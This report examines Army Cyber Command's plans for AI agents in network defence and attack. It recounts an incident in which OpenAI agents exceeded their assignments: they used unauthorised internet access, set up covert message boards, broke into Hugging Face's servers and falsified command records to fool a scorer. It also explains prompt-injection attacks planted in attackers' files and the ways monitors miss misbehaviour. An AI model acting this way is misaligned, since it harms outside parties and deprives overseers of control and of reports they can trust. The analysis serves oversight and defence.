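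A protection team could easily give an agent an impossible task. If commanders send it to find an intruder on a network that has none, it can succeed only if they accept "nothing found" as a good result. If its trainers reward only discoveries, the agent might report harmless files as malware or search computers it has no permission to enter. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task can't be done, and the Army could test its agents for the same behaviour by sending them to clean networks.

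The incident also weakens Eubank's argument that agents trained for a work role won't go rogue. OpenAI's agents also had narrow assignments, but went beyond them when the assignments proved impossible.

### The warnings that people saw

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble nearly eight weeks before they stopped the agents. The accounts by OpenAI, METR and Axios give this sequence:

- **Late May.** An internal team sees an agent using an early version of the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
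- **June 27.** A security tool raises an alert, which staff trace to the message board. They decide that the evaluation doesn't need to stop.
- **July 4 and 5.** The agents send so many requests to the shared software service that it fails. Security staff investigate, repair a flaw and rebuild the service, which happens to wipe the message board. The leaders of this response don't know how much the agents have been communicating.
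- **July 7 and 8.** The tests restart, and agents set up new message boards within about a day.
- **July 11 and 12.** The agents break into Hugging Face's servers and spread through them.
- **July 19.** Another alert leads to a wider investigation, and OpenAI begins to stop the tests.

People did notice, but different groups knew different parts of what was happening, and nobody with the power to stop the tests put those parts together. OpenAI had software that reads a model's reasoning and flags misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

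All of this began in a sandbox, where ARCYBER sends its agents to make mistakes safely. The Army therefore needs to watch agents as closely there as on the live network. ARCYBER's daily meetings about guardrails could help if someone raises small oddities as well as obvious failures.

Reconstructing the incident was hard even with full access. The transcripts were so long that METR's team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable", and it used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, because agents had learned to alter the record of what some of their commands did. The alterations METR found were small tests, and the agents apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. An Army supervisor who reads an agent's log therefore has reason to want a second record, kept on a machine the agent can't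 reach.

### What "none have strayed" can prove

In October, Eubank said that none of ARCYBER's agents "have strayed to this point" and credited the command's "tight framework", Lawrence reported. He presumably meant that no agent had acted outside its permitted role. He can't have meant that the agents never make mistakes, because he had explained in August how people correct them.

How much a record without failures proves depends on how many tasks the agents have done. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of straying on each task, independently of the others. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without straying is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an agent doing 50 tasks a day would stray about once every two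 days.

The bound holds only if someone would have noticed every failure. If supervisors notice only a share *d* of failures, the bound rises to about 3/(*n* × *d*).

| Tasks with no known failure | Upper bound if people notice every failure | Upper bound if people notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The Army has not published *n*. As a rough illustration, if each of the 17 agentic mission elements had finished one task a day between Eubank's August and October talks, the total would be 918 tasks and the bound about 0.3%. That record would be respectable if people checked the work, but weak for agents that act alone thousands of times a day.

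Even a large sample of tasks could mislead supervisors, because agents' failures may not be independent. METR looked at 533 agents that were already on the message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Watching those agents complete thousands of tasks separately without incident would have revealed little about what they would do once they could talk to each other.

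The bound also no longer holds when the tasks or the guardrails change. If an agent has never disconnected the wrong server because it has never had permission to disconnect servers, its record doesn't show whether it would make that mistake if permitted. Eubank plans to loosen the guardrails in steps, and after each step the count for the newly permitted actions should restart from zero. The governance board that decides when agents may work alone would need that count for each kind of task.

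### An agent that reads the attacker's files

An adversary might be able to control an agent without breaking into it. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. For example, an attacker might write in a file on a hacked server that the security team has already cleared the machine and that the agent should close the case.

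A person would find such a sentence suspicious. A language model often treats it as suspicious too, but it can't reliably separate orders from evidence, because it receives its instructions, the soldier's question and the attacker's file as one stream of text. Programmers dealt with a similar weakness in databases, called SQL injection, by strictly marking which part of a message is a command and which is data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that this remedy doesn't work for language models. Developers can label untrusted text, scan for attacks or train a model to give its instructions priority, but they are adding a distinction that the technology "inherently does not" make.

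The centre suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers, like a clerk with keys to a records room who acts on forged memos. Since nobody can guarantee that the model will spot every malicious instruction, the sensible response is to limit what it can access. One of the centre's experts, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use case" for a language model.

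Defensive agents are unusually exposed because their job is to read what attackers leave behind, whereas an office assistant could avoid documents from strangers. A host analyst agent opens the intruder's files, and a network analyst agent reads traffic that the intruder sent. Even someone without an account can put words into a log, since many systems record the username from a failed login.

Whether a supervisor would notice an attack depends on what the attacker wants. If the hidden text causes an agent to isolate a healthy server, the request goes to a person for approval, or at least the server's users complain. If it causes the agent to ignore an infected server, the supervisor sees nothing, because human approval applies only to actions and an agent that doesn't report the infection has no action to submit. To catch this, someone has to re-examine a sample of the cases that agents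 have closed, or run a second check with software that doesn't use a language model.

A successful injection could also spread. If an agent stores a false lesson from an attacker's file, the lesson could shape its later missions and those of any copies that share its notes. Agents also influence one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. On a protection team, a manipulated host analyst agent could pass the attacker's false claims to the network analyst agent, which would receive them as a colleague's findings.

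An adversary could interfere with the model before it reaches the Army. Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, told Congress in April that AI models are vulnerable "at every point in their supply chains", from training data to final deployment. The danger remains if ARCYBER uses openly available models instead of the big companies' models, and it then has to check for itself where they came from and whether anyone has altered them.

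Army officials know that adversaries could attack their agents. Eubank told reporters in April that the command was at a "very nascent stage" of learning to defend its own AI, according to Axios. Participants in the wargame he had just attended explored how to lure and manipulate an enemy's agents, so the Army presumably expects such tricks to work. Sok asked companies to ensure that new agents would not give attackers more to target, because "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed".

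The main official guidance is *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which CISA released on May 1, 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies want organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" (as quoted by the AI company TinyFish) until security practices and testing methods mature. They put resilience, containing risk and being able to undo an agent's actions ahead of efficiency.

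ARCYBER's sandbox, tight starting limits and human oversight fit this advice. So do the kill switch and undo function that the Army wants for Project Griffin, though ARCYBER has not said whether Task Force Lexington's agents have them. The guidance comes partly from the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, so a military command can't easily dismiss it as civilian advice.

### An ordinary mistake at great speed

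An agent can do a lot of damage while following its instructions, even when no attacker is involved. Suppose it has permission to isolate infected laptops and mistakes a new, legitimate update program for malware. If it isolates one laptop every ten seconds and a supervisor notices after ten minutes, it will have cut off 60. An analyst who needed ten minutes per laptop would have cut off one in that time, and a complaint would probably have arrived before the analyst cut off another.

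Undoing the damage may take much longer than causing it. If a technician needs three minutes to check and reconnect each laptop, the 60 laptops will take three hours. Ordinary security software has caused similar problems. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No AI agent was involved, but CrowdStrike's software was a trusted defensive program with deep access to many machines. The failure of OpenAI's software service on July 4 is a closer parallel, because the agents overloaded it by using it so much.

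Eubank called the command's work with agents a "delicate dance" because "they move a lot faster than humans move", AFCEA reported. His remedy is to teach an agent the right way after it makes a mistake, but that works only once someone has found the mistake, and by then it would be too late for the laptops.

A limit on the agent's pace would help more. The harness could let it isolate five laptops an hour and then make it wait for a person, so the same error would cut off five laptops instead of 60. But the limit would also slow the agent during a real attack on hundreds of computers. A supervisor could raise the limit after checking the first five laptops, which takes minutes, whereas approving every laptop would take hours.

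Mistakes that leave things as they are would be harder to spot. An agent that mistook an attacker's address for a backup service's might close thousands of alerts overnight. If it closed 5,000 and was wrong about 1% of them, a supervisor who checked 50 at random would have only about a 40% chance of finding even one error. To have a 95% chance, the supervisor would need to check about 300, which would take ten hours at two minutes per alert.

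### Supervisors who stop looking

All these checks depend on people continuing to pay attention, which is difficult when a machine is usually right. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence *automation bias*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. The people without the aid monitored better. Those with it missed events it didn't flag, and sometimes followed its advice when their other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it.

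The participants were not soldiers and the aid was much simpler than an AI agent, so the size of the effect may differ at ARCYBER. But supervisors there could make both kinds of error. A supervisor might not look for an intruder because the agent found none, or might approve isolating a healthy server despite a note that explains its odd traffic.

*Alert fatigue* comes from too many false alarms. If nine agents each run 200 searches a day and a monitoring program wrongly flags 1% of harmless searches, the supervisor gets 18 false alarms a day. If an agent does something harmful once every ten days and the program always catches it, only about one alarm in 181 is real. After dismissing a hundred alarms in a row, the supervisor has learned to ignore them.

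The same thing can happen to approvals. If an agent's requests are right 99% of the time, a supervisor who approves all of them without reading them will be right 99% of the time and finish much sooner than one who reads them.

Some airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage to test whether the screener is looking. ARCYBER could similarly plant requests that a careful analyst should refuse. If an analyst refused 30 of the 40 planted requests, the command would know that this analyst catches about 75% of such errors, and could use that figure as *d* in the bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean tasks, the bound would then be about 1.3% instead of 1%. Analysts who know that some requests are fake would also have a reason to read every request.

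The Army can also change what happens when a supervisor is unsure. On June 27, OpenAI's staff left the evaluation running. The company now expects them to pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would have made a large difference in July, when the attack took days, but it is too slow for an agent that could isolate 180 laptops in half an hour. For actions like that, software would have to pause the activity automatically and let people decide when to resume it.

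### Teams in which no agent takes responsibility

Research on teams of agents gives reasons to doubt that having agents check one another would take some of this work off people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The comparison covered five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement per model.

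In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, so no program could do both, and the agents had to choose between patient safety and cost.

Teams chose savings more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. They missed about 16 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

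When the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's results when working alone, or in a team on another task, were therefore a poor guide to how a team would behave. ARCYBER qualifies its agents one role at a time, which would not reveal this problem.

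Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task, where they consistently accounted for part of it with only one model.

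Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Teams whose members reviewed each other's work still did worse than single agents, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped a little with two of the models on the sepsis task. Teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and one agent became the safety lead, with authority to fix a problem in any part of it. These teams matched or nearly matched single agents on both tasks, except with Opus 4.6 on the news task, where a gap of 8 points remained.

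The experiments used only Claude models, and building a program is different from hunting for an intruder. But the forced choice between two goals is realistic enough, because a protection team also has to weigh the network's safety against keeping it running. A network analyst agent that notices something odd about a computer outside its assignment might leave it for the host analyst agent, which never looks because it wasn't assigned that computer either. A supervisor who checked the agents one by one would find that each had done its job.

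An all-agent protection team should therefore have someone responsible for the whole network. Giving an agent the full powers of the safety lead in the experiment would be risky on an Army network, since an attacker who manipulated that agent could reach everything. A safer lead agent could read every agent's findings but change nothing, and would report directly to a person with the authority to act.

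### The Army's reply

In response to these worries, Eubank says that each agent has a narrow role and works within guardrails based on human experience. Other officials argue that holding back would be more dangerous because adversaries already use AI against the United States. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said in August that failing to counter adversaries' use of AI would put the Army at a "disadvantage".

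Narrow roles and guardrails mainly address the fear that an agent will exceed its orders. They work much better when they are built into the permissions of the agent's account than when they are only written instructions, which many of OpenAI's agents recognised and then disregarded. Human experience is also an incomplete guide to what agents will do. For example, soldiers given an impossible assignment rarely join hundreds of colleagues in attacking an outside company, so guardrails based on past human errors might not cover such an attack.

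The same limits reduce the damage from manipulation and fast mistakes but don't make either less likely. An agent that can only sort alerts can't disconnect a server, but it can still close the wrong alert, which may be all an attacker wants. Narrow roles could even make matters worse in a team if every agent ignores what is outside its assignment.

The argument about adversaries is a reason to accept the three dangers, not evidence that they are small. It is still a serious argument, because if people can't keep up with automated attacks, an Army without agents will miss intruders too, and a fair comparison would count those losses. But it supports some uses of agents much better than others. Letting an agent search the logs for intruders that nobody has time to look for adds little risk if people still do their own checks. The Army could end up worse off, however, if the agent closes alerts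 that people would otherwise have read. To find out, ARCYBER would need to measure how many intrusions are missed under each arrangement.

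## How would agents respond to attacks on the Army's network?

The Army's main plan for automated defence is Project Griffin, a pilot of a system that would block traffic or disconnect computers when it estimated that an attack was likely. The Army is buying this system from companies, separately from the agents that Task Force Lexington builds. The project grew out of a half-day meeting at the Pentagon on April 27, 2026.

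### The April wargame

The Army invited executives from 14 technology companies to a tabletop exercise, a wargame in which participants talk through a situation. Twelve companies let the Army name them. According to Axios, they included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Darktrace.

The scenario was set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war against US military networks. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told Breaking Defense that the enemy used AI to launch "salvo after salvo" of attacks that kept adapting to the Army's defences. Each executive suggested how to handle the conflict, and officers and officials then asked questions. Nobody simulated the individual attacks. According to the U.S. Army, participants had to discuss how AI agents could improve its defences and how to protect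 a network that mixes old and new equipment.

An exercise like this can produce good ideas, but it can't show whether they work. Many of the advisers also sell the kind of product they were advising on, so the Army would have heard few arguments for buying nothing. Amazon Web Services later won one of Griffin's two awards, but more than 100 proposals competed, so that isn't evidence of favouritism. Pugh had told the executives that he wanted existing products that could help at once. Eubank came away with 19 points, none of them a product. He said the most important was to decide how much risk to accept from agents, which led to his idea of a continuum between peace and war.

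Pugh's office identified about 20 possible projects and chose three, which it runs under a programme called Army Rapid Development of Cyber Defense Systems:

- **Project Griffin** would let agents respond to attacks as well as detect them.
- **Panoptic Junction** is an older ARCYBER tool that detects suspicious activity. Pugh wants it to take action too, and AFCEA reports that he mentioned "agentic deception agents" in the same breath.
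- **Automated purple teams** would test the security of the Army's network and its suppliers. A red team attacks a network and a blue team defends it, while a purple team combines the two so that the defenders learn from each attack.

Breaking Defense's *Army cyber defenses need ‘dedicated funding’ for AI, top official says* (2026) lists the deception agents as the second project and doesn't mention Panoptic Junction. Pugh didn't explain what the deception agents would do. Security companies use the term for software that feeds intruders false information, for example by showing them a fake server full of worthless files. The wargame covered ways to lure and manipulate an enemy's AI agents, so the Army may intend to deceive software as well as people.

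The purple teams would extend work that ARCYBER's human red teams already do with AI. In 2025, the red teams received GHOSTCREW, a tool that predicts possible attack routes and recommends responses but leaves the decision to a person, FedTech reported.

Griffin addresses what Pugh sees as the biggest gap. "We're fantastic at leveraging AI for detection," he said after the wargame, but a person still has to act on what the AI detects, as soldiers who use NimbusAI do now.

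### How IRON would handle an alert

Griffin's central system is the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. The Army's request to companies, reproduced in IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, calls it a "context filter" that automates defensive actions on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. Suppose a computer in an Army warehouse tries to contact 300 other computers within a minute. The example is invented, but its steps are based on the request and Lawrence's account of the solicitation.

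1. *Alerts arrive.* A network sensor reports the burst of connections, and IRON receives the alert almost immediately, along with alerts from other security tools.
2. *IRON examines the context.* An intruder looking for other computers to attack could cause this burst, but so could the Army's own inventory software. IRON might check whether the warehouse had scheduled an inventory scan and whether anyone had just logged in from an unusual place.
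3. *IRON compares its confidence with a threshold.* Administrators might require 95% confidence before it disconnects a computer. If IRON is 97% confident that this is an attack, it goes ahead.
4. *An existing security tool acts.* IRON sends a command to a "policy enforcement point", a tool that can already control the computer, such as Microsoft Defender or Tychon. That tool cuts the computer off.
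5. *IRON writes a record.* It opens or updates a service ticket for every action, so a technician who gets a call from the warehouse can see what happened.

The third step depends on whether IRON's confidence is accurate. If it reports 97% confidence in 1,000 cases, about 970 of them should turn out to be attacks. If only 700 were, IRON would disconnect 300 healthy computers while appearing to follow a strict rule. The Army could test this by letting IRON recommend actions for a few months without carrying them out, then comparing its confidence with what investigators found.

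For now, IRON is allowed to use seven kinds of command. Published descriptions mention temporarily blocking traffic at a firewall, isolating a computer and patching a vulnerability, but they don't list all seven. A fixed list is a safeguard if the security tools reject all other commands, because a mistaken or manipulated agent can then do only a few kinds of damage.

The solicitation also requires a "master kill switch" and an "undo" function. The switch must stop pending autonomous actions "at higher tiers" within seconds, which presumably means it cancels the more serious actions IRON has not yet carried out. Milder ones, such as short firewall blocks, might continue. An administrator would need the undo function to reverse an action IRON has already taken.

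Some commands are harder to undo than others. A temporary firewall block expires on its own. An isolated computer can be reconnected to the network, but its user has still lost working time. A patch may already have restarted a server or broken a program that depended on the old version, and removing it reopens the weakness it fixed. The undo function is therefore a good reason to let IRON block traffic automatically, but a weaker reason to let it install patches.

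### A million alerts and 100 real ones

IRON's biggest problem may be that few alerts are real attacks. The Army has not published its own numbers, so the following numbers are illustrative, but they match the rate at one working security centre, where 0.01% of network alerts were real.

Suppose IRON receives a million alerts a day, and 100 of them come from real attacks. If it flags 99% of the real ones and 1% of the harmless ones, it will flag 99 real alerts and 9,999 harmless ones. If it acts on everything it flags, only about 1% of its actions will respond to real attacks.

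Because only 1 in 10,000 alerts is real, a system that classifies 99% of alerts correctly could still be wrong in 99% of its actions.

Administrators could raise the confidence threshold, which would reduce the false alarms but make IRON miss more attacks. The rates in this table are also invented.

| Threshold | Real alerts caught (of 100) | Harmless alerts flagged | Wrong actions a day | Share of actions that are right |
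|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| Medium | 90 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| High | 80 | 0.01% | 100 | 44% |
| Very high | 60 | 0.001% | 10 | 86% |

At the highest threshold, most of IRON's actions are right, but it ignores 40 of the 100 real alerts. People or other software would have to catch those.

More evidence can improve this trade-off. The odds that an alert is real start at 1 to 9,999. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the rate at which it appears in real attacks divided by the rate in harmless cases. IRON's first check has a ratio of 99% / 1% = 99, which raises the odds to 1 to 101.

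Suppose a second check looks for contact with known malicious addresses, and finds it in 95% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones. Its ratio is 95, so the odds that a flagged alert is real rise to nearly even. Of the 10,098 flagged alerts, about 94 real and 100 harmless ones remain, so 48% of the actions are right. That is slightly better than the high threshold in the table, and IRON misses six real alerts instead of 20.

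This is the best argument for a context filter, but the multiplication works only if the two checks err independently. If a new backup program connects to hundreds of computers and uses an address wrongly listed as malicious, it will fail both checks, and the second check won't prevent the false alarm.

False alarms do less harm when the action can be reversed. With the low threshold, there are 101 wrong actions for every right one, so acting is worthwhile if ignoring a real attack does more than 101 times as much harm as a wrong action. That could easily be true of blocking a single outside address for ten minutes, which most people would never notice. It is much less likely to be true of isolating a computer. If a technician needed three minutes to check and reconnect each one, 9,999 wrong isolations a day would take 500 hours of work, or more than 60 full shifts.

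IRON could therefore use different thresholds for different actions. It might block all 10,098 suspicious connections for ten minutes, use that time for the second check, and isolate only the 194 computers that failed both checks. A technician would need five hours to deal with the 100 wrong isolations. Patches could wait for a person. The solicitation seems to allow this, because it calls for administrators to set thresholds that determine "certain response levels".

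Even a short block could cause trouble if it interrupted a service that a unit needed. If one wrong block in 100 did this, there would be 100 interruptions a day. An adversary might also provoke a block by making harmless traffic from an Army supplier look like an attack.

The arithmetic is too simple because it counts every alert separately. One intrusion often causes dozens of alerts, so IRON could miss several and still find the intruder. A single badly written detection rule might also cause half of the false alarms, and a person could fix it in an afternoon. The Army's pilot should report how many attacks IRON caught and, for each kind of action it took, how many were right.

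### Panoptic Junction's 87%

Panoptic Junction is the only one of the three projects with a published accuracy figure. In August 2025, FedTech reported that the prototype had detected malicious activity with an "87% success rate".

Panoptic Junction predates the wargame. President Biden's executive order on AI required the Pentagon to pilot the use of AI to find and fix weaknesses in government software and networks. U.S. Cyber Command led the pilot and chose Panoptic Junction for it, according to DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*.

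Panoptic Junction first reads threat intelligence and the records the Pentagon uses to authorise computer systems, which describe how each system is built. It uses these to identify the threats that matter most to a particular part of the network. A second set of AI functions then searches that part's event logs for signs of those threats, so a warehouse system and a payroll system would get different searches.

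One of its main targets is an intruder who "lives off the land" by using programs already on a computer instead of bringing malware. An administrator's remote-control program looks normal in a log even when an intruder is using it. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon used such methods to get into US critical infrastructure. The tool's information about how a system is supposed to work should help, because the tool can detect that a payroll server has no reason to run a remote-control program.

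The 87% figure doesn't account for false alarms. In the illustrative example, if a tool caught 87 of the 100 real alerts and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, under 1% of its alarms would be correct. If it flagged only 0.01% of the harmless ones, about 47% of its alarms would be correct, but its detection rate would still be 87%. The planned improvements for the pilot included "false positive reduction", so the prototype probably raised more false alarms than its users wanted.

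The figure also came without the number of attacks in the test or any description of them. Its meaning depends on whether testers staged, for example, ten obvious attacks or 500 subtle ones, and on whether the tool had to find a whole intrusion or each event in it.

Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, Eubank's predecessor, told DefenseScoop that everything the prototype missed was either a failed attack or activity that could count as harmless. Missing a failed attack is less serious than missing a successful one, but defenders would still want to know that somebody had tried to get in. If some of the missed activity was harmless, it should not have been counted as malicious, so the testers may have disagreed about which activity was malicious.

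DefenseScoop reported in late 2024 that the tool was about to enter a 12-month pilot. In August 2025, Barrett said ARCYBER was expanding it into a 12-month production pilot. These may have been two consecutive pilots, or one that started late. Either should have finished by about August 2026, when Pugh gave no new figures but said the tool does "a really good job of identifying potential threats" and asked how to let it act on them.

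A detection rate measured on a tool that only raises alarms is weak support for letting the tool act on them. An analyst who reads a false alarm loses a few minutes, but a tool that acts on one might disconnect a healthy server. Al Mollenkopf, the ARCYBER science adviser who leads the project, would need to measure how often the tool raises false alarms before giving it that power.

### The two awards and Task Force Secure

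The Army published its request for Griffin on August 20 and gave companies one week to send short proposals. It received more than 100, narrowed them to ten and chose two, Pugh told the October AUSA meeting. In the last week of October, the Army announced the winners, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a company that supplies and connects technology for large organisations. The pilot is worth $2.6 million in total.

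Only World Wide Technology's part has a public description. According to Harper, one of the company's executives wrote on LinkedIn that it and its partner Crogl would connect AI agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use. Some connections will use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to other software. This would help IRON receive alerts and send commands. Neither company answered Harper's questions, so it is unclear whether they are building parts of one system or two competing versions. Wayne Sok, the Army product manager, said in August that Griffin would include several products.

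The project manager for cyber warfare, in the Army's acquisition organisation, runs the pilot. Lawrence reported that ARCYBER will operate the finished capability through Task Force Secure, a unit led by a lieutenant colonel. Eubank has not said how many people are in the unit or whether it will set IRON's confidence thresholds.

After the wargame, the Army said it wanted to try promising tools within 30 to 90 days. It took six months to make the awards, which is quick for military buying but slower than that goal. If the 90 days started at the end of October, the pilot would finish in late January 2027. By early December 2026, the Army had not announced any results.

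A lack of funding could delay the next stage. Pugh told Breaking Defense that ARCYBER can't pay for its AI work from its operating budget alone, and he wants dedicated funding for AI in cyber defence across the Army. He also asks for monthly reports on each project and brings together the officials who can remove obstacles.

### How IRON and the Cyber Protection Team might fit together

Griffin and Task Force Lexington both belong to ARCYBER's work on automated defence, but their agents have different jobs.

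| | IRON | Task Force Lexington's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Amazon Web Services, World Wide Technology and partners | About ten soldiers and civilians |
| Main job | Respond to alerts within seconds | Do the work of analysts and other specialists |
| Starting point | An alert from a security tool | A mission or a task from their human team |
| Permitted actions | Seven kinds of command | Whatever the guardrails for each work role allow |
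| Human control | Administrators set thresholds and can stop or reverse actions | A person is in the loop for all work, according to Eubank |

ARCYBER will have to settle the disagreement in the last row. Eubank told DefenseScoop in August that the command had not let any agent "assume risk", but the request for IRON is for software that acts automatically. If IRON's agents later respond without a human operator, as Pugh has suggested they might, the officer who sets the threshold will in effect accept the risk of every wrong action it allows.

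Neither Eubank nor Pugh has explained how the two systems would work together. Presumably, IRON would stop an attack in its first seconds and the protection team's agents would investigate afterwards. In the warehouse example, IRON would isolate the computer, and a host analyst agent would then look for the program that caused the connections. The analyst agent would get from IRON's service ticket the time the trouble began and the steps IRON had already taken.

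The agents could also send their findings back to IRON. For example, an analytic support agent that found an intruder's address in old records could ask IRON to block it across the network. This would be safer than letting the agent change firewalls itself, since IRON would accept only a few kinds of request and record each one. But IRON would then depend on the agent's judgement. If both systems used the same model, they might make the same mistake, so IRON's approval would be a weaker check than it seemed.

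The two systems could also interfere with each other. If a protection team left an infected server running to watch the intruder, IRON might isolate it within seconds, which would warn the intruder and end the investigation. The team would need a list of computers that IRON must leave alone, with an expiry time for each entry in case someone forgot to remove it. An intruder who could edit the list could use it to hide from IRON, so only people should be able to change it.

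## What is the Army planning for attack?

The Army wants AI agents that can carry out attacks for two purposes. Some simulate attacks on its own network so that staff can fix weaknesses before an enemy finds them. Others would act against adversaries, under an ARCYBER programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. The two uses require overlapping technical skills, but mistakes in a foreign network could do more harm and be harder to stop. Staff at an Army base can tell the testers to stop if an agent crashes the wrong server, whereas a foreign hospital whose server was hit by mistake wouldn't know whom to contact.

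### Attacks on the Army's own network

Eubank said in August that ARCYBER has an "agentic red team" to play the attacker in tests. DefenseScoop reported that Task Force Lexington does this work for anyone in the command who asks. Eubank has not said how many agents the red team has, or whether they attack the live network or a copy.

These agents could help train the defensive ones. When a defensive agent misses a real intruder, its trainers may not notice either. If the intruder is one of the command's own agents, the trainers can record everything it does and count what the defenders miss. The results may overstate the defenders' skill if both sides run on the same model, because the attackers may try only the methods that the defenders expect.

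GHOSTCREW, the Army's earlier AI tool for red teams, advises people, who carry out the attacks themselves. *Red Team Deployed* (2025), the contractor Peraton's announcement that it had won the work, describes software that monitors what an operator is doing and recommends tools, ways to use them and broader strategies, so the operator doesn't have to stop and explain the situation. The announcement came out on August 18, 2025, one day before Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, then ARCYBER's commander, described the tool at a conference, so the red teams probably didn't have a finished version yet.

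GHOSTCREW also collects knowledge from the operators' behaviour to use in later operations. A record of how experts attack would be useful for training agents to attack without one, though Peraton doesn't mention that use.

In the same speech, Barrett listed the Army's long-term aims for AI. According to FedTech, they included autonomous defensive operations in cyberspace and electronic warfare, but not autonomous cyber attacks on adversaries. Ten months later, ARCYBER was asking companies for software to carry out such attacks.

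### What ECHOTRIBBLE is for

ARCYBER is buying ECHOTRIBBLE through ArCTIC, the command's own technology centre, and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), which holds events where companies and universities propose solutions to the command's problems. The same two organisations handled GHOSTCREW.

*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the programme records that are public on CFIC's website. Biddle obtained other documents for The Intercept, including a list of answers to potential contractors' questions. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) summarises Biddle's article.

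| Detail | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| The software moves through infrastructure on its own, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets" | Public records and The Intercept's documents |
| It "must operate with minimal human oversight" | Public records and The Intercept's documents |
| Delivery of a prototype around November 23, 2026 | Public records |
| The programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions | The Intercept's documents |
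| Neutralising can mean disabling a threat "completely or temporarily", or deleting it | The Intercept's documents |
| The Army can set "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack | The Intercept's documents |

The phrase "minimal human oversight" is public, but the offensive purpose is known only from a leak. Someone who read only the public phrases might think the software was for hunting intruders on the Army's own network, since defenders also use the word "threats". In the leaked answer, the purpose is "primarily" offensive, which leaves room for some defence.

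The definition of neutralising is also ambiguous. "Deleting the threat from the target" sounds more like cleaning a computer than destroying one. ARCYBER might, for example, want to remove an enemy's hacking tools from a server the enemy has taken over. This would resemble a protection team's work at a base, but the server would belong to someone else, who hadn't asked for help.

Disabling a target temporarily could limit the harm from mistakes, for the same reason that a short firewall block is safer than a patch in Project Griffin. It is unclear whether a person or the software would choose between a temporary and a permanent effect.

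### One company and a missed date

ArCTIC and CFIC presented ECHOTRIBBLE to industry in Augusta, Georgia, on June 24, 2026. According to Stanciuc, the 43 people who attended came from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Dakota State University and an Air Force cyber squadron. Companies then submitted 65 white papers, and five of the companies presented at a virtual event from October 6 to 8. On October 8, the assessors picked one company, which CFIC has not named. CFIC said on its website that a statement of work (what the company has to do) and a contract would follow.

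In the June slides, the planners scheduled the prototype for around November 23, about six months after the start of work. That would put the start in late May, before ARCYBER had presented the programme to companies. The planners may have counted the command's own preparations as work, or written the schedule when they still expected an earlier start.

The company had only 46 days between its selection and the planned delivery. Delivery in that time is possible, since Task Force Lexington says it made its first agents in about 45 days, and the company may already have had similar software. But if the Army still allows six months, the prototype is due in April 2027 at the earliest, and later if the six months start with the contract.

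Judging roughly by GHOSTCREW's pace, a contract for ECHOTRIBBLE would come at the end of December 2026. On February 12, 2025, CFIC and ArCTIC held an event on AI tools for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. About 70 people from companies and universities registered, according to MAXISIQ (2025), a company that took part. GHOSTCREW probably began at this event, and Peraton announced its GHOSTCREW contract about six months later.

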